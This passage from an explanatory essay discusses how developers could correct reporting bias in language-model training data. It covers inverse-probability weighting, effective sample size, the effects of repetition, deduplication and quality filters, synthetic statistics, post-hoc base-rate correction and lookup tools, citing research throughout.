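Inverse-probability weighting weights each record by one divided by the probability that its event was recorded. In the earlier example with 95 events of kind A and 5 of kind B, each A event had a 0.01 chance of being recorded, so each A record gets a weight of 100. Each B event had a 0.5 chance, so each B record gets a weight of 2. The expected 0.95 records of A then count as 95 and the expected 2.5 records of B count as 5, which match the true numbers of events.

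Reweighting works only for events that have some chance of being recorded. Nobody recorded the forty people who used the icy step safely, and zero records multiplied by any weight is still zero. Survey statisticians have the same problem when a group in the population has no records in the data. Song and Hong (2026) note in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that weighting by group is then impossible.

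Large weights also make estimates unstable. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 10 have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted documents that would hold as much information:

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,990² ÷ 100,990 ≈ 39.

With 1,000 equally weighted documents, an estimated share of 50% would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. With 39, it is 8 points. The 10 documents have half the total weight, so a single invented story among them would make up 5% of the weighted corpus.

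Analysts often limit the largest weight. The table shows what this does to the example.

| Largest weight allowed | Weighted share of the 10 documents (%) | Effective number of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 6.5 | 6 | 788 |
| 20 | 17 | 284 |
| 100 | 50 | 39 |

Limiting weights to 6.5 keeps most of the information, but it gives the 10 documents 6% of the weight when they should have 50%. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) similarly warns that trimming extreme weights in medical data changes the quantity being estimated.

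Weighting barely reduces the effective sample size when the weights are nearly equal. Song and Hong weighted a million synthetic profiles of South Koreans to match official counts by age, sex and province. The weights ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24, so the effective number of profiles was still about 998,000. Recording rates in the news vary far more, differing at least a hundredfold between heart disease and homicide.

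*Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) tested weighting in a scenario where the data included 90% of one group and 1% of another. The weighted estimate was wrong by about 6 percentage points, even when the analyst knew the correct form of the selection model. Stratification, which averages each group separately and combines the results according to the groups' known sizes, had an error 758 times smaller. But for events on the web, the sizes of the groups are the base rates the analyst wants to find.

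### What repetition does to a model

Developers usually apply a weight by changing how often a document appears in training. A document with a weight of 100 then appears 100 times, and the model may memorise its wording without learning much more about its subject.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from repetition in models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90% of the training text was new and 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. They kept the total amount of text constant and varied the size of the pool, so each document repeated more often when the pool was smaller.

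A moderate number of repeats did the most damage. In the worst case for the largest model, a pool of 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times, and the model predicted new text only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds as much computing. Larger pools repeated only a few times did less harm. So did smaller pools, perhaps because they take up little of a model's capacity.

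A weight of 100 is therefore in a risky range for a model of that size. The 10 documents in the example would also make up half of the training text rather than a tenth, which could make the harm worse. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the most damaging number of repeats was about 1,400 for the smallest model and fell as the models grew. The researchers measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text, so the experiment does not show whether repetition could still improve a model's base rates.

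A few repeats are much safer. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a whole corpus up to about four times did almost no harm. Beyond that, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the damage grows faster than the number of repeats. For *NE-BERT* (2026), a model for languages of northeast India, the developers gave a hundredfold weight to languages with as few as 1,002 sentences when choosing the vocabulary, but used the raw counts in training because they feared overfitting.

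Very large weights can still work if there are many different records to repeat. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) raised seven rare languages to 1% each of a collection of 100 billion captioned images. Maori's share rose roughly a thousandfold from 0.001%, which was still about a million images. The model did considerably better on the rare languages overall and only slightly worse on the common ones.

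A developer could avoid repetition by discarding documents instead. Keeping the 10 heavily weighted documents and one in every hundred of the others would give the right mix but leave only about 20 documents out of 1,000. The developer could also show the model each document once and multiply the document's effect on the model by its weight. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the influence of such weights faded over repeated passes once a network could fit its training data. This may matter less for language models, which are trained on much of their text only a few times and cannot predict every next word perfectly.

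### Weighting by subject

Developers already reweight corpora by subject, though to improve test performance rather than to correct for recording rates. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and question-and-answer forums. They trained 512 small models on different mixtures of topics, did the same for formats, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two tests. To avoid running out of documents, they never increased a category's share by more than a factor of 6.5.

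A model with a billion parameters trained on the new mixture averaged 54.6% on nine tests, compared with 51.6% for one trained on the original mixture, so changing the shares of subjects has a measurable effect. But the researchers chose the weights to improve test scores, and doing so need not bring the text closer to real frequencies. The weights also differed greatly between the two tests, with more science and technology for the one on academic knowledge and more home, hobbies and fashion for the one on common sense.

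Weighting whole documents to match the world would be harder, because a single page mentions things that people record at different rates. A local news report may mention both a kitchen fire, which is rarely reported, and a murder, which is heavily reported, and one weight cannot be right for both. Weights for whole topics have a similar problem. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains that adjusting a survey to known population totals gives wrong answers, however large the sample, if the adjustment variables do not fully explain who took part. A weight for "health" would likewise leave heart attacks over-reported compared with other causes of chest pain.

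### How deduplication and filtering change frequencies

Curation changes the frequencies in a corpus even when nobody intends to reweight it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) studied 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, a large open web corpus. Keeping only the latest copy of each web address cut the English articles from 79 million to 21 million but those in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million, so the English share fell from 67% to 36%. The extra copies came from repeated crawls of the same pages, so they were not evidence of how often the events in the articles happened.

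Deduplication can bring a corpus closer to real base rates when reports of newsworthy events are copied more often. Suppose there are 5 murders and 100 burst pipes, and newspapers print the same report on each murder 20 times but the report on each burst pipe once. The corpus then has 100 reports of each kind, and removing the duplicates restores the true ratio of 5 to 100. But if newspapers had reported only 10 of the burst pipes, the ratio after deduplication would be 5 to 10.

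Deduplication can also remove separate reports of dull events. Two notices about burst pipes may differ only in the street and the date, so software that removes near-copies could delete one. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the most repeated passages were mainly page templates, advertisements and automatically generated messages. Passages with few copies were more often ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted articles. The developers of xGen-small (2025) instead record how many crawls and how many different websites each document appeared in. An auditor could use these counts to trace copying, but can't do so once both the copies and the counts are gone.

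Quality filters probably move a corpus further from everyday life. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and articles popular on Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. People eat every day, and personal posts may be the best source for dull events, so such a filter would make reporting bias worse.

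This study also found that such filters favour wealthy, educated, urban areas, though each effect was modest. The filter did not favour news outlets with a better record of factual accuracy, so it would not have reduced false reports.

Later studies found similar biases in newer filters. In *Data Caricatures*, 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Wang and colleagues found that filtering captioned images for quality lowered scores on tests of cultural diversity.

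Wettig and colleagues showed that much of a filter's benefit can come from changing how often each topic and format appears. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which selects educational pages, raised the average test score from 51.6% to 54.2%. They then copied only the filter's mix of topics and formats, choosing pages at random within each category, and obtained 84% of that gain. For another filter they obtained only 35%, so that filter depended more on choosing particular pages.

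None of these studies compared a corpus with real base rates before and after filtering. An educational filter might have opposing effects, removing reports of ordinary events but keeping more pages that state how common those events are.

### Adding the missing text

An analyst who knows enough to reweight a kind of event can already estimate how often it happens, and the simplest way to give a model that estimate is to state it in the training data. Developers could add official tables, or sentences that give each figure with its population, place and year.

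Adding a table of statistics once may not be enough. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) suggests that a model gradually forgets a fact between encounters, so it never learns facts that come up too rarely. The statistics would probably have to appear many times in different words. A less direct approach is to describe individuals, but when Plečko and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on stories about survey respondents, the models learned little about the population.

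Synthetic text can change a model's associations. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) added a copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, with the gender reversed, which made the corpus 59% larger. A small model trained on this corpus learned some aspects of language more slowly at first, but ended with nearly normal performance and much less gender bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

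This method represents the genders equally, which is inaccurate for many occupations. To match a real rate, developers would have to add fewer sentences. Suppose 98 of 100 sentences about an occupation describe women, while women make up 90% of its workers. Adding 9 sentences about men would lower women's share of the sentences to 98 out of 109, or about 90%.

Official tables can make a synthetic population accurate in the characteristics the tables cover. NVIDIA used Korean statistics to generate the million profiles that Song and Hong studied. The share of any group defined by age, sex and province was within 1.81 percentage points of its share in the April 2026 population register. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of each person's work, hobbies and family, and correct ages do not make those details representative. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated training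 text for Indian languages, found caste bias in its Hindi text. The textbook-style passages had less religious bias than the source documents, but still had some.

Developers should label synthetic text, or a later audit could count invented people and events as real ones.

### Correcting the answers

A developer can also correct a model's probabilities after training. If the model interprets the evidence correctly but starts from the wrong base rate, the correction is

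corrected odds = model's odds × true base-rate odds ÷ model's base-rate odds.

In the earlier diabetes example, the model started from 24% instead of 8% and so reached 39%, or odds of 0.63. Multiplying by the true starting odds (8/92) and dividing by the model's starting odds (24/76) gives odds of 0.17, which is the correct probability of 15%. This correction requires knowing both the true rate and the rate the model assumed, and a model may not use the same rate every time.

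Calibration is a more general adjustment that aims to correct a model's probabilities so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A developer fits a calibration curve to questions with known answers, then applies it to other questions. Calibration has the same weakness as the single curve for correcting web shares, because if a model gave Southwest and JetBlue the same probability, their calibrated probabilities would also be the same.

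Adjusting the make-up of a simulated population does not help if its members give the wrong answers. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reweighted simulated survey panels to match their target populations. The average error went from 17.6 to 17.7 points when the simulated people had to commit to answers and stayed at 10.6 when they gave probabilities. The panels' characteristics were already within 5.4 points of the targets, so most of the error must have come from the answers.

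Retrieval gives the model documents to read before it answers, which can help when the documents contain the answer. But an open web search may return the same over-reported events that biased the training data. Web search did not raise GPT-4.1's scores on the survey tasks where Plečko and colleagues tried it.

A lookup tool that searches only official statistics would avoid this problem, and its owner could update it without retraining the model. The hard part is matching the question to the right figure. The number of plane crashes, for example, depends on whether private flights are included. The tool should therefore return the definition, population and date along with the number.

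Lookup works only when a suitable statistic exists and the model searches for it. It would not change the jobs a model gives to characters in a story, or the country an image generator shows when a prompt names none. For images, a developer could pick a country at random, with probability proportional to its population, and add it to the prompt. Like lookup, this leaves the training data unchanged.

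### Should the corpus match the world?

Rare events often deserve more attention than their frequency suggests. A corpus that covered causes of death in proportion to how many Americans they kill would have roughly 40,000 articles on heart disease for each one on terrorism, and a model trained on it might learn too little about terrorism to be useful. This is a strong objection to reweighting but not to adding statistics, because a text can cover something rare at length and still state that it is rare, as a medical textbook can with a rare disease.

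A model must also learn how people talk. If "yellow banana" were as common in text as yellow bananas are in the world, a model would learn to mention the colour when people wouldn't. It would also be worse at detecting when a writer mentions something unusual. However, GPT-3's different answers to colour prompts with "most" and "some" suggest that a model can learn both how people write and what is typical. Labels could make the distinction clearer, and Wettig and colleagues cite research in which models did better after training on pages labelled by source.

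The most serious objection is that no single population is right for every question. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes, in describing how it weights a sample of web pages, that "the choice of target determines the question answered." A doctor in Seoul and a doctor in Lagos need different disease rates, and both may need different rates next year. Even Korean official statistics differ on age, sex and province. Song and Hong found that including foreign residents in the census changed some group's share by 1.31 percentage points. The profiles were within 0.56 points of the 2024 census of Korean nationals, so the choice of population mattered more than the profiles' errors.

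A lookup tool can use a different population for each question, or prompt the user to specify one. Text labeled with its population also lets a model learn different rates of the same thing for different populations. Reweighting the corpus, by contrast, requires developers to choose one mix in advance for everyone.

### Which correction suits which use

| Use | Most suitable correction | Main limitation |
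|---|---|---|
| Saying how common something is in a stated population | Look it up in official statistics | Many things have no official count |
| Estimating the frequency of an event with no official count | Weight the counts outside the model and publish the estimate | The recording probabilities may be wrong |
| Simulating a population, or filling in details that a prompt omits | Draw the characteristics from official tables | The tables cover few characteristics |
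| Improving a neglected language or subject that has many varied records | Increase its share of the training data | Too much repetition harms the model |
| Teaching a skill that captions rarely describe | Pay annotators to describe the missing details | Good descriptions are expensive |
| Understanding and imitating how people write | Leave the frequencies alone | The model still needs real rates from elsewhere |

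Reweighting a whole corpus to match the world is a poor choice for any of these uses. It would make more sense if a few weights could correct thousands of kinds of event at once, including kinds that nobody had audited. Fithian and colleagues made a similar correction for eucalypts because they could assume that the geographical pattern of recording was the same for every species. On the web, the same newspaper reports almost every murder and hardly any burst pipes, so a weight for the newspaper would not correct the difference in how often it reports the two.
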